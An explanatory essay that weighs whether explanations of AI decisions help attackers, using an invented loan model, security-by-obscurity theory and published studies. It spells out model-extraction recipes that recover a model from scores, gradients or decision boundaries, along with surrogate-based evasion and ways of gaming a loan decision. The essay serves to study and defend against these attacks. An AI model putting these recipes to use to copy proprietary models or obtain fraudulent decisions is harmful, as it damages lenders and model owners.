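# Does explaining how an AI system decides help attackers? The risk compared with ordinary network and password attacks

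## What is exposed, what attackers want, and how to compare the risks

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates the term, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with its own explanation component. The European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act now add to the demand, according to *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues), a survey of the security problems that explanation methods bring.

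Organisations that use AI to approve loans, flag fraud or block malware face requests to explain its decisions. Some object that whatever helps a customer understand a decision also helps a criminal exploit it. Others answer that criminals already get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched software, so explanations add little. The dispute is about the marginal risk of an explanation, which is how much more an attacker can do with it, or how much more easily or cheaply, if everything else the attacker knows and can do stays the same.

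### One lender, seven kinds of disclosure

Take an invented lender whose software scores applications for small loans. The software is a decision system, meaning that a trained model produces or strongly shapes the decision. The model reads four features of each applicant (monthly income, monthly debt payments, years in the current job, missed payments in the past year) and computes

z = 0.002 × income − 0.004 × debt + 0.1 × years − 0.8 × missed − 3

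It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The lender approves applicants who score 0.5 or above, which means z is at least zero. The five numbers in the formula for z are the model's parameters, the values it learned in training. An applicant with an income of $2,800, debt payments of $600, two years in the job and one missed payment gets z = −0.4 and a score of 0.40, so the lender refuses the application. Real models are usually larger and less tidy, but this one is small enough to show what each kind of disclosure reveals.

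| What the lender releases | In this case | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with a stated reason | "Refused: income too low" | One feature that counted, and in which direction |
| Confidence score | 0.40 | How far the application stood from approval |
| Feature attribution | Income −1.0, missed payments −0.6, debt −0.4, years in job −0.3 | How much each feature pulled z down, compared with an average applicant |
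| Counterfactual | "With an income of $3,000 you would have been approved" | A nearby application on the other side of the line |
| Input gradients | 0.002, −0.004, 0.1, −0.8 | How fast z moves as each feature changes |
| Published code | Type of model, list of features, training procedure | Everything except the trained values |
| Published parameters | All five numbers | The whole model |

An explanation is information released about why the model gave an output, beyond the output itself. A confidence score is part of the output, so it is not an explanation. Confidence scores still belong in the table because an attacker who already has exact scores needs much less from an explanation.

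Two common methods produce feature attributions. LIME fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one case and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to split the gap between this applicant's result and the average result, giving each feature a share. The figures in the table follow SHAP's logic, measured against an average applicant with an income of $3,300, debt payments of $500, five years in the job and 0.25 missed payments. The average applicant has z = 1.9 and this applicant has z = −0.4, so the four attributions add up to −2.3.

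Martens and colleagues use almost the same counterfactual, also with $3,000, as their example of an explanation that exposes proprietary information, because the applicant learns the bank's income threshold. In the model above, it exposes a little less than it seems to, because the $3,000 threshold holds only for people with this applicant's debts and history. Someone with the same two years in the job but no debts or missed payments would pass at $1,400. A counterfactual is a local explanation, true of one case, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall.

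A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. If the model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant, those rates are the weights, so one response reveals everything except the constant. In a more complicated model, the rates hold only near the input that was queried, so the attacker has to query other inputs too.

The order of the table is therefore rough. For this lender, gradients plus a score reveal more than published code does. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026; "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge") reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and warns against assuming that richer explanations always leak more. An explanation that is useful to a person may leave out the numerical structure that an attack needs.

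An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and structure. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs without seeing its parameters. Researchers have used "black-box" both for a service that answers yes or no and for one that returns full gradients, although an attacker learns far more from gradients. Oksuz and colleagues criticize this usage, so they record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the service returns.

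Someone who knows a model completely may still not know the whole decision system. Martens and colleagues point out that such systems often wrap the model in business rules, black lists and white lists, so the lender might refuse everyone on a fraud list whatever the value of z. Explanations can also be wrong. Martens and colleagues give examples of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it, and of two runs of SHAP that name different important features because the random seed changed. An attacker who relies on such an explanation wastes effort, just as a customer would.

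### Four things an attacker might want

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper that draws lessons for AI from computer security, points out that security has no single, fixed definition for engineers to meet in either field. We therefore can't judge whether an explanation helps attackers without first specifying what they want.

One goal is to break into the lender's computers to steal money or customer files, or to hold the business to ransom. Attackers usually do this with the methods described in the reply above, such as using a stolen password. Knowing from a letter that income counted for −1.0 does not help them get into a server. Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications and mapped the attacks that explanations can strengthen, and breaking into a computer is not among them.

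Attackers may also want to copy the model. The attacker submits applications, collects the answers and uses them to train a surrogate model, a private imitation of the target. Researchers call this model extraction, a term that also covers recovering the model's parameters. They often judge the result by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same output. A surrogate that agrees with the lender's model on 900 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 90%. A competitor might want the copy to save the cost of building a model, while a fraudster might use it to test applications without the lender seeing them.

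A third kind of attacker wants private information about people. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record helped train the model. If the lender trained only on past borrowers, a positive answer reveals that the person once took out a loan. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a private record, or one hidden attribute of it such as race or sex. Oksuz and colleagues stress the need to ask whose record it is. It may come from the training data, but it may also be an application a customer has just submitted, and protecting the training data does not protect that customer.

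An attacker may also want a wrong decision. In evasion, someone changes an input so that the model decides wrongly in their favour, for example by forging a payslip that shows $3,000. In gaming, people change their behaviour or their data to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. Suppose the refused applicant moves $100 of monthly debt payments into her husband's name. Her z rises by 0.4 and the lender approves, though the household is no more able to repay. An applicant who finds better-paid work and earns another $200 a month is using the explanation as the lender intended, which is neither evasion nor gaming.

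Reviews of the field group attacks differently, which affects what their totals include. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) puts copying and data recovery under confidentiality, and evasion and poisoning (tampering with the training data) under integrity and availability. Oksuz and colleagues cover only copying and personal data, not evasion. Achieving one goal can also help an attacker with another. For example, an attacker can use a good surrogate to test membership inference or evasion. An intruder who reaches the right server can also copy the model file without sending any queries.

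### The worry and the reply

In the opinion article *The AI Transparency Paradox* (Harvard Business Review, December 2019), Andrew Burt argues that producing more information about an AI system brings real benefits but also creates risks. He warns that explanations can be hacked, extra information may leave the system more open to attack, and disclosures can invite lawsuits or regulatory action. He wants organisations to think carefully about how they manage, share and protect what they learn about their systems.

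Some later work supports the suspicion that small disclosures can hurt security. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies attackers who craft misleading inputs on a surrogate model and then try them on the real target. Both the target and the surrogate can be either ordinary or hardened against such inputs. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target in this respect, so knowing only whether the target is hardened can sometimes be enough to damage its security. This supports Burt's side of the argument, though somewhat indirectly, because disclosing that a model is hardened does not explain any of its decisions.

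Gorelik (2019), a developer who had worked on a cancer-detection model, replied to Burt the same month in a short blog post, *Is security through obscurity back?* Gorelik read Burt's article as a case for security through obscurity, the practice of relying on secrecy about a system to protect it, and argued that ending transparency would not stop hacking attempts and would make them harder to defend against. Gorelik conceded that openness creates opportunities for hacking and abuse, but treated them as a reason for openness.

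Gorelik does not say how the hackers get in. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, addresses this in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020). He argues that a system whose model could be stolen through careful queries is more vulnerable to someone hacking into the computer that stores the model. Likewise, a system that leaks its training data through queries is much more vulnerable to attacks on unpatched software. He compares this to cryptography, where attackers outside academic papers largely bypass encryption because everything around it is much less secure (Schneier 2023, a repost of the essay).

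The argument that explanations add little risk because hackers get in anyway combines Gorelik's claim with Schneier's, but it goes further than either. Schneier himself warns that a weaker link elsewhere does not justify ignoring the security of machine learning. Extending his comparison of queries with break-ins to explanations requires a further step, because explanations may make querying easier. His comparison is also about obtaining a model or its training data, which an intruder can copy from a disk. An attacker who wants a bad loan approved cannot get that decision by copying files.

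### Measuring the difference

Oksuz and colleagues give the comparison a formula. For an attack A and a measure of success M, where higher is better for the attacker,

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can send. Δ, which they call the marginal leakage, is the attacker's success with the explanation minus success without it, with K and Q held fixed. M, the measure of success, depends on the attacker's goal. For copying, it might be fidelity at a given query budget, or the number of queries saved in reaching a given fidelity. For membership inference, they recommend counting how many true members the attacker finds while false alarms stay rare, because an attack that exposes 1% of people with near certainty and guesses about the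 rest looks harmless if judged by its average success.

In the example of the invented lender, how much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. If the lender returns exact scores, the attacker can invert the logistic formula to get z. Each application then gives one linear equation in five unknowns, so five suitable applications reveal the whole model. If the lender also returns gradients, one application is enough, because the gradients are the four weights and the score supplies the constant. An attacker limited to one query can therefore copy the model perfectly with the explanation but has no hope of doing so without it. For an attacker allowed five queries, Δ is zero, because the copy is perfect either way. If the lender had returned only approvals and refusals, the attacker would have needed many more applications to locate the boundary, and gradients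 would have saved most of that work.

Published attack results seldom isolate the effect of explanations. Of the 25 studies in the review, 13 concern extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion (one study counts twice), and many of them changed more than the explanation. One study introduced explanations together with a new way of sending multiple queries, and its tests showed that both contributed to the attack's success. A high success rate "using explanations" is therefore a rough upper bound on what the explanations contributed. The studies that do isolate this contribution run the same attack with and without explanations and change nothing else.

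### How an explanation reaches an attacker

The formula takes for granted that the attacker has e. Oksuz and colleagues found five ways of getting it.

The obvious case is a target-released explanation, such as one a lender sends to an attacker who applies for a loan. A worried lender can include less in its explanations or limit how often anyone may request them.

Neither step fully deals with explanations that attackers derive themselves. An attacker can submit applications that differ only in income and see where the decision flips to work out income's influence, or train a surrogate model and run SHAP on it. Both methods are possible even if the lender has released no explanation. This supports Burt's critics, because when attackers can make their own explanations, the official one only saves them effort.

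In secondary disclosure, the lender explains a decision to an honest customer and the explanation later leaks, because she forwards the letter, posts it online, or has her mailbox broken into. Since the attributions depend on her income and debts, an attacker who has studied how the lender's explanations behave may be able to work back to those figures. The customer requested the explanation about herself, and the attacker is a third party who need never have queried her record. Query limits are therefore little use, while encryption, access controls and short retention periods help. The risks from explanations and from password attacks also overlap here, since an attacker can use a stolen password to get the explanation, which can itself make the mailbox worth reading.

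Privileged access covers material that only insiders normally see, such as calculations of how strongly each training record influenced the model. An auditor or a dishonest employee might have this access. The remaining path is a released global artifact, such as a short decision tree that the lender publishes to approximate its whole model. Anyone can download the tree and study it for years, and the lender cannot meter its use or take it back.

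### When a cheaper attack changes anything

Marginal leakage is the difference between an attack with the explanation and the same attack without it. Assessing the claim that hackers get in anyway also requires the prices of different attacks, because the claim is about which attack they would choose. The prices below are illustrative.

Suppose a stolen employee password that opens the lender's model server costs $500, and copying the model through queries costs $2,000 in fake applications and labour. An attacker who minimises cost buys the password. If the lender then starts explaining its decisions, each query reveals more about the model, and the cost of copying it through queries falls to $900. Marginal leakage is positive, but the attacker still buys the password because it costs less. If explanations had instead cut the cost of the query route to $200, the attacker would have switched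 and saved $300. If a is the cost of the password route, and b and b′ are the costs of the query route before and after explanations, the attacker saves min(a, b) − min(a, b′), which is zero until b′ falls below a.

This fairly describes what Schneier's argument implies for explanations. I think few people would dispute the arithmetic for an attacker who fits the argument, but many attackers do not fit it.

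A stolen password may not get the attacker what she wants. A customer's password opens only that customer's account, and an employee's may open a mailbox but not the model server. The applicant who wants a loan she should not get would need the login of someone who can overturn decisions, and doing so may leave a trace in the lender's logs. If no password would get her the loan, a is effectively infinite, and the fall from $2,000 to $900 is worth the full $1,100 to her.

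Attackers also differ in skill and in their willingness to take risks. A criminal ring may know where to buy passwords. An ordinary applicant tempted to misstate a few facts does not, but she can read a refusal letter for free. Suppose the fraud is worth $1,000 to applicants like her. If it costs $2,000 to carry out, none of them will attempt it, but if the lender's explanations lower the cost to $900, some will. The explanations could therefore lead new amateurs to commit fraud even if they gave professional thieves no help.

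The $500 cost of the password route can also change. If the lender gives its staff physical security keys and that cost rises to $3,000, querying becomes the cheapest way in, and the explanation, which previously saved the attacker nothing, now saves $1,100. Explanations can therefore matter more as an organisation improves its network defences.

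## Theory: when secrecy protects a system

Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), traces the argument over whether to hide how a system works to a January 1883 article on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, so that security rests on the key alone.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001) illustrates the difference between a system and its key with a toy cipher that turns letters into consecutive numbers. The method is the system, and the number that stands for A is the key. This cipher has only 26 keys, so anyone who knows the method can try them all. A modern cipher has too many keys for any known computer to try, so its designers can publish everything except the key.

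Hiding how a system works can still help. Swire, a law professor, points out that the Allies could make progress against Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, only after spies had learned enough about how it worked. Kerckhoffs argued that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works.

### Does a model have a key?

The model's parameters are the obvious choice of key, but the invented lender's five numbers make a poor one. The lender could publish its code and its list of features and keep only those numbers secret, which would nominally follow Kerckhoffs's advice.

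A good key is random, so nobody can guess it from its purpose, but anyone who has worked in lending can guess that income counts in an applicant's favour and missed payments count against. A rival with similar loan records could train a model that mostly agrees with the lender's. Using a good cipher also reveals nothing useful about its key, whereas every answer from the lender's model reveals something about the model, and five suitable exact scores reveal all of it.

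Each user also has a separate key, so, as Swire notes, a thief who steals Bob's key still can't read messages to Alice. The lender, however, uses one model for everybody, so a trick that works for one applicant will probably work for the next.

The difference is clearest after a leak. If someone steals an employee's password, the lender can cancel it and issue another within minutes. The stolen password is then useless because the new one is unrelated to it. To replace a model, the lender has to retrain, test and deploy it. Even then, the new model will resemble the old one because it learns from much the same borrowers. If income predicted repayment last month, it will probably do so next month, and most of what the attacker learned will still be true. The lender could drop useful features to make the new model different, but its lending decisions would then be worse.

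A lender can still build something like a key into the rest of the decision system. For example, it can pick one applicant in ten at random and ask the employer to confirm the stated income. It can publish this rule, because each draw is new and a forger can't tell from the rule who will be checked. Or the lender can check every income with the employer and stop relying on secrecy for that feature. Knowing that the threshold is $3,000 then helps a forger little. Checking incomes does not stop an applicant who moves debt into her husband's name, because the figures on her form are true.

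### Anderson's symmetry

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a designer should assume, whereas Anderson asked whether opening a system helps attackers more than it helps the people trying to fix it. He answered this question for software, using the theory of how programs become more reliable as people test them.

Suppose a random test triggers a particular bug with probability ε. The chance that the bug is still undiscovered after t tests is about e^(−εt). Testers remove every bug they find and add no new ones. Anderson shows that in a large program after long testing, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so rare bugs greatly outnumber common ones. To get E, the chance that the next test fails, add up the rates of the bugs that survive:

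E ≈ ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program about ten times as reliable.

Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the vendor's testers have the code and the attacker doesn't, secrecy lowers the attacker's chance of finding a bug on each try from K/t to K/(λt). But if the testers also lack the code, their t tests find only as many bugs as t/λ tests would with it. More bugs remain, so someone with the code would have a λK/t chance of finding one on each try. Without the code, the attacker's chance is λ times lower, so it is K/t, the same as if the code had been open to everyone.

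With K = 1, λ = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing, the attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug in the open program. In the closed program, testers achieve in 10,000 hours what they would achieve in 1,000 hours on the open one, but the attacker also works at a tenth of the speed and so again needs about 10,000 hours.

Commercial software does get some testing from insiders who have the code. Anderson argues that their testing soon stops mattering, because a few dozen insiders may test the software first and tens of thousands of outsiders may test it later. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' testing would far outweigh the insiders' earlier work.

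That step fails for most explanations of loan decisions. The lender's staff have the parameters whether or not customers get letters, so withholding the letters slows the attacker but not the staff. In this case Anderson's formula gives K/λt, and secrecy helps. The symmetry would return if outsiders found most of the faults and reported them to the lender. A customer who sees from her letter that the lender has recorded the wrong debts will probably report it, but she has no reason to report a discovery that she can get a loan by shifting debt to her husband.

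Fixing a model is also harder than the theory assumes. A programmer can usually remove a bug without making the program worse, but if the lender removed debt from its model to stop applicants shifting debts, the model would predict repayment less accurately. Both differences weaken Gorelik's claim that ending transparency would make attacks harder to defend against, at least where the defender already has full access to its own model.

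Anderson expected the symmetry between open and closed systems to break in practice, sometimes in favor of closed systems and sometimes in favor of open ones. After someone publishes a new type of attack, checking whether it works on open code may be quick, while building a test for a closed product takes longer. But vendors who can keep bugs quiet may not fix them. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. He also describes a vendor that had nine months' warning of a flaw and spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Users can also leave the work of finding and reporting bugs to one another.

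The asymmetry he considered most relevant to security comes from large numbers of rare bugs. If a system has a million bugs and each causes a failure once in a billion hours, together they cause one about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find a way in. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having already found that bug. Image classifiers and malware filters may be similar, because they accept so many possible inputs that nobody can check more than a tiny share.

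Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that his theorem had caused consternation because people read it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The evidence on real software suggests that disclosure can help attackers first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that when researchers disclosed flaws fully rather than in a limited way, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. Unlike those disclosures, though, an explanation of a refused loan usually doesn't describe a specific flaw.

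### Swire's conditions

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts with two slogans that cannot both be generally true. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, and a Second World War slogan held that loose lips sink ships. To resolve the conflict, Swire considered separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, whereas Anderson began with symmetry and looked for exceptions.

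| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrets | Information sharing |

An army that publishes a map of its booby traps helps the enemy and gains nothing. The developers of a widely used program may gain a lot from publishing a flaw, because thousands of strangers need to install the repair and the developers can't inform only the honest ones. Information sharing between police or intelligence agencies is harder to judge, because the people they are pursuing need the same facts as the agencies do.

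How much a disclosure helps attackers depends largely on what they could find out anyway. Swire's 2001 draft explains this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch a trespasser the first time, but it won't catch him again, or his friends if he can warn them. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and loses value as attackers learn from repeated attempts and tell others. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort, so its owner should not depend on hidden traps.

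A model that anyone can query without limit is in the same position as the firewall. Suppose someone with the refused applicant's debts and history wants to find the lowest income the lender would accept. She could try $5,000, then $2,500, and keep halving the range. Ten applications would find a threshold anywhere between zero and $10,000 to within $10. If applications are free and instant, a counterfactual that reveals the $3,000 threshold saves her a few minutes. If the lender accepts one application every six months, it saves her about four and a half years. The same explanation therefore helps her far more when queries are scarce.

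Limits on queries do not always hold. In a mailing-list exchange about Swire's work, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Either can be right about an AI product, depending on where it runs. A criminal who buys a malware scanner and runs it on his own computer can test as many files as he likes without the vendor seeing them. But the lender's model runs on the lender's server, where staff can count applications and investigate if one address sends forty.

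Setting a sensible limit also requires estimating how much an attacker learns from each try. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, thought Swire had underrated how hard this is. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), he warned that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn make bad decisions, because they believe an attacker will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make.

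They also discussed when disclosure would give attackers no new information. Swire compared this with the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which share prices already reflect all information, public and private. Shostack thought that was too demanding, since attackers need only enough information to succeed. Swire accepted that if Shostack was right, there was less reason for secrecy. The reply that explanations add little therefore depends only on whether the attackers in question already know enough to succeed. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge often spreads slowly, and that many attackers follow a script without understanding it and give up when a step fails. A clear explanation could help these attackers even if an expert would learn nothing from it.

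Hidden surveillance is Swire's main exception to the rule that attackers learn about hidden defences through repeated attacks. A trespasser who falls into a pit discovers it, but he can walk past a hidden camera every night without learning where it is. Similarly, a fraudster learns something each time a bank immediately blocks a suspicious payment, even without an explanation. If the bank lets the payment through and secretly refers it to an investigator, the fraudster learns much less, and an explanation would reveal something that repeated attempts might not. The lender can therefore explain its credit scores without revealing how it detects people probing them.

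In Swire's table, a loan explanation usually does little to help defenders, because the lender runs the only copy of the model and its customers have nothing to repair. Most loan explanations therefore belong in the left-hand column, near the public domain if queries are easy to make and near military secrets if they are limited. They may still be worth giving for reasons unrelated to security, such as letting customers challenge mistakes. A company's own view of what to disclose should not be treated as neutral. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire warned that incentives can open a large gap between what organisations disclose and what would be best for society.

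### A game about one disclosed fact

Swire rated the two effects as high or low without putting numbers on them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lucas Fenaux, Christopher Srinivasa and Florian Kerschbaum, quantifies the value of keeping one fact secret, namely whether the defender has hardened its model against misleading inputs. They released the paper in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

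Fenaux and colleagues consider an attacker who prepares images on a surrogate model, with changes too slight for people to notice, and needs only one try at the target. This is close to Swire's first-time attack, where secrecy should be most useful. They exclude attackers who know the target's parameters or can query it freely because, they argue, owners can keep parameters secret and limit queries. This also excludes the attackers whom detailed explanations would help most directly.

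The researchers collected 190 image classifiers and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and 163 as targets. Some classifiers sorted small images into the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the rest sorted larger images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. For each of nine attacks, the researchers measured the share of test images that the target got wrong.

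Fenaux and colleagues published these averages for ImageNet in the conference version:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.4% wrong | 30.0% wrong |
| Hardened | 31.3% wrong | 32.3% wrong |

An attacker does better with a surrogate that matches the target. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate of hardened targets also rose, from 14.8% to 20.4%, when the attacker switched to a hardened surrogate. But two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did worse against hardened ImageNet models when they used hardened surrogates. How well the surrogate resisted attack made little difference.

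The researchers then compared two games in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the secret game, the attacker and defender choose at the same time. In the disclosed game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice before responding.

If the defender discloses whether its model is ordinary or hardened, the attacker uses a surrogate of the same type. On the ImageNet averages, the model then gets 57.4% wrong if it is ordinary and 32.3% wrong if it is hardened. The defender therefore chooses a hardened model, and the value of the disclosed game to the attacker is 32.3%.

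Neither side can settle on one choice in the secret game. If the attacker always used a hardened surrogate, the defender would switch to an ordinary model and cut errors from 32.3% to 31.3%. The attacker would then switch to an ordinary surrogate and push them up to 57.4%. Each side has to choose at random, with odds that give the other nothing to exploit. Let q be the chance that the defender uses an ordinary model. The attacker's two surrogates do equally well when

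57.4q + 30.0(1 − q) = 31.3q + 32.3(1 − q)

which gives q = 2.3/28.4, or about 8.1%. Putting that back into either side gives an error rate of about 32.2%. The same method has the attacker using an ordinary surrogate about 3.5% of the time. Disclosure thus raises the error rate from 32.2% to 32.3%, a difference of 0.08 percentage points before rounding, or about four of the 5,000 test images.

This calculation uses averages, whereas Fenaux and colleagues calculated the games separately for each attack. Disclosure helped the attacker in five of nine cases on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and in six of nine on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33 points. Averaged over all nine attacks, including those for which disclosure made no difference, the gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. The largest single effect was 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks,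 as a real attacker would, disclosure helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues still conclude that obscurity helps, because revealing even one fact, without naming the defence or describing the model, lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. They expect the trade-off to persist in more realistic settings, where the defender has more options to mix. Their results also suggest that the fact helps an attacker more if they would otherwise guess wrongly. Against hardened CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate produced an error rate of 16.9%, compared with 29.5% for the best attack with a hardened surrogate. The advantage is much smaller in the game because the attacker already expects the defender to harden the model most of the time.

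This result is weaker evidence for secrecy than it appears, because the disclosed game does not let the defender announce a random policy. As the researchers acknowledge, the attacker can then never do worse in the disclosed game than in the secret one. The comparison could therefore show only that disclosure hurts the defender or makes no difference. If the defender could announce that it uses an ordinary model 8.1% of the time and hide only which model is running today, the attacker would again get 32.2%. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the policy is the system and today's draw is the key, and the defender loses the 0.08 points by revealing the draw.

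Secrecy's small advantage on ImageNet also depends on counting mistakes that the models make without any attack. Ordinary models get 24.2% of the images wrong and hardened ones 28.3%, which is why a defender would sometimes want to use an ordinary one. If those mistakes are subtracted from the averages, hardening is the better choice against either surrogate, and the defender loses nothing by disclosing it. A defender who cares about overall accuracy is right to count the mistakes, and for a few individual attacks, including one called AutoAttack, disclosure would hurt the defender whether or not they are counted. But much of the measured benefit of secrecy comes from being free to use a more accurate model some of the time.

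None of this measures the risk from a full explanation. In the game, knowing that a model is hardened helps the attacker choose between two surrogates. A feature attribution or a counterfactual may suggest which input to change and by how much, and the attacker can learn more from further queries. The game does not include further queries, and its attacker accepts any wrong label, whereas a loan applicant wants one particular answer and cannot adjust her income the way an attacker adjusts pixels. The game also leaves out outside testers and customers who spot errors, so transparency cannot help the defender in it.

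## Experiments on copying a model from its explanations

The attacker in Fenaux and colleagues' game needed only one try at the target and never saw an explanation. Copying experiments let the attacker send many inputs and keep the responses, so researchers can measure the extra information that explanations leak by how many fewer queries the attacker needs with them.

### A linear model with d features

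A linear model with d features has d weights and a constant, so an attacker who wants to copy it must find d + 1 numbers. For the invented lender, d is 4, so the attacker had to find five numbers, and one gradient and one score were enough to find them all. The same is true however large d is.

Returning the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of z hardly slows the attacker. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the gradient of a logistic score s is the weights multiplied by s(1 − s), and the attacker knows s. The refused applicant has a score of 0.40, so s(1 − s) is 0.24 and the lender would report 0.00048 for income. Dividing by 0.24 gives the original weight of 0.002.

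An attacker who sees scores but not gradients needs d + 1 queries and solves the resulting equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this on logistic models for six datasets in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested, and the probabilities matched to within a billionth. The number of queries didn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of loan records would take as many queries to copy as one trained on a thousand, if both used the same features.

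Copying a model on a commercial service took more work. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon accounts and then attacked them as an outsider would. Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before applying the model, so the researchers first had to find where each range began and ended. Copying a model that predicted income from United States census data took 1,485 queries, which cost $0.15 and took about two and a half minutes.

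If the service returns only approvals and refusals, the attacker has to search for the boundary between them by changing one feature at a time and repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer flips. Tramèr and colleagues used a method of this kind, devised by Lowd and Meek, and needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as when the service returned scores. A less exact method matched the target model on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries.

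If the lender doubled all five of its numbers, every z would double and the scores would change, but every decision would stay the same. An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals can therefore copy the decisions but not the scores, whereas a gradient and a score together reveal both. Someone who only wants to know which applications would pass could find out without the gradient, which replaces about 41 queries if the service returns exact scores and about 2,050 if it returns only decisions.

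### Neural networks

Milli and colleagues studied a simple kind of neural network with d inputs and h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others. The network then outputs a weighted sum of the units' results, using a second set of weights. Across any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model with a constant gradient, but the weights of that linear model can differ between regions.

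An attacker can use this to find the units one at a time:

1. Draw a random line through the space of possible inputs and request the gradient at two points on it. If the gradients differ, at least one unit switches between the two points.
2. Request the gradient halfway between them, keep the half in which it changes, and go on halving until the two points are so close that probably only one unit switches between them.
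3. Subtract one gradient from the other. Only one unit's contribution has changed, so the difference gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign.
4. Repeat until all h units are known, then use 2h ordinary outputs as equations to work out the signs.

Each search takes on the order of log h steps, so the whole attack takes on the order of h log h queries. An attacker who gets one output number per query needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has dh + h parameters. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 units, h log h is a few hundred and dh is 78,400, ignoring constant factors. *SoK*, Oksuz and colleagues' review of 25 attacks, calls the ordinary queries "label queries", but in Milli and colleagues' proof they return the model's numerical output. A service that returned only yes or no would give the attacker less information.

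The same attack works without explanations. The attacker can change each of the d inputs slightly, see how the output changes, and estimate a gradient from about d extra queries. Milli and colleagues show that this also produces an exact copy, using on the order of dh log h queries in total, where h is the number of hidden units, so gradients again save a factor of about d. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose units have linearly independent weights, and they left open whether it extends to deeper networks.

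They tested deeper networks by experiment. They trained some copies to match only the target's outputs and others to match its gradients as well. The attacker had 10,000 unlabelled images and knew the target's type of network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, copying the same type of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 ordinary ones. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of gradients, because a gradient for one MNIST image contains at least 784 numbers, one for each pixel.

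Gradients helped the attacker less with larger image classifiers. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of ten. They helped very little when the attacker guessed the wrong type of network and tried to copy VGG11 with ResNet-18. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy versions of an image to make the explanation clearer, helped the attacker about as much as raw gradients.

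In another test, the attacker had no digit images and sent random noise instead. Ten gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with only 71%. Within that budget, the explanations made the copy more accurate as well as saving queries.

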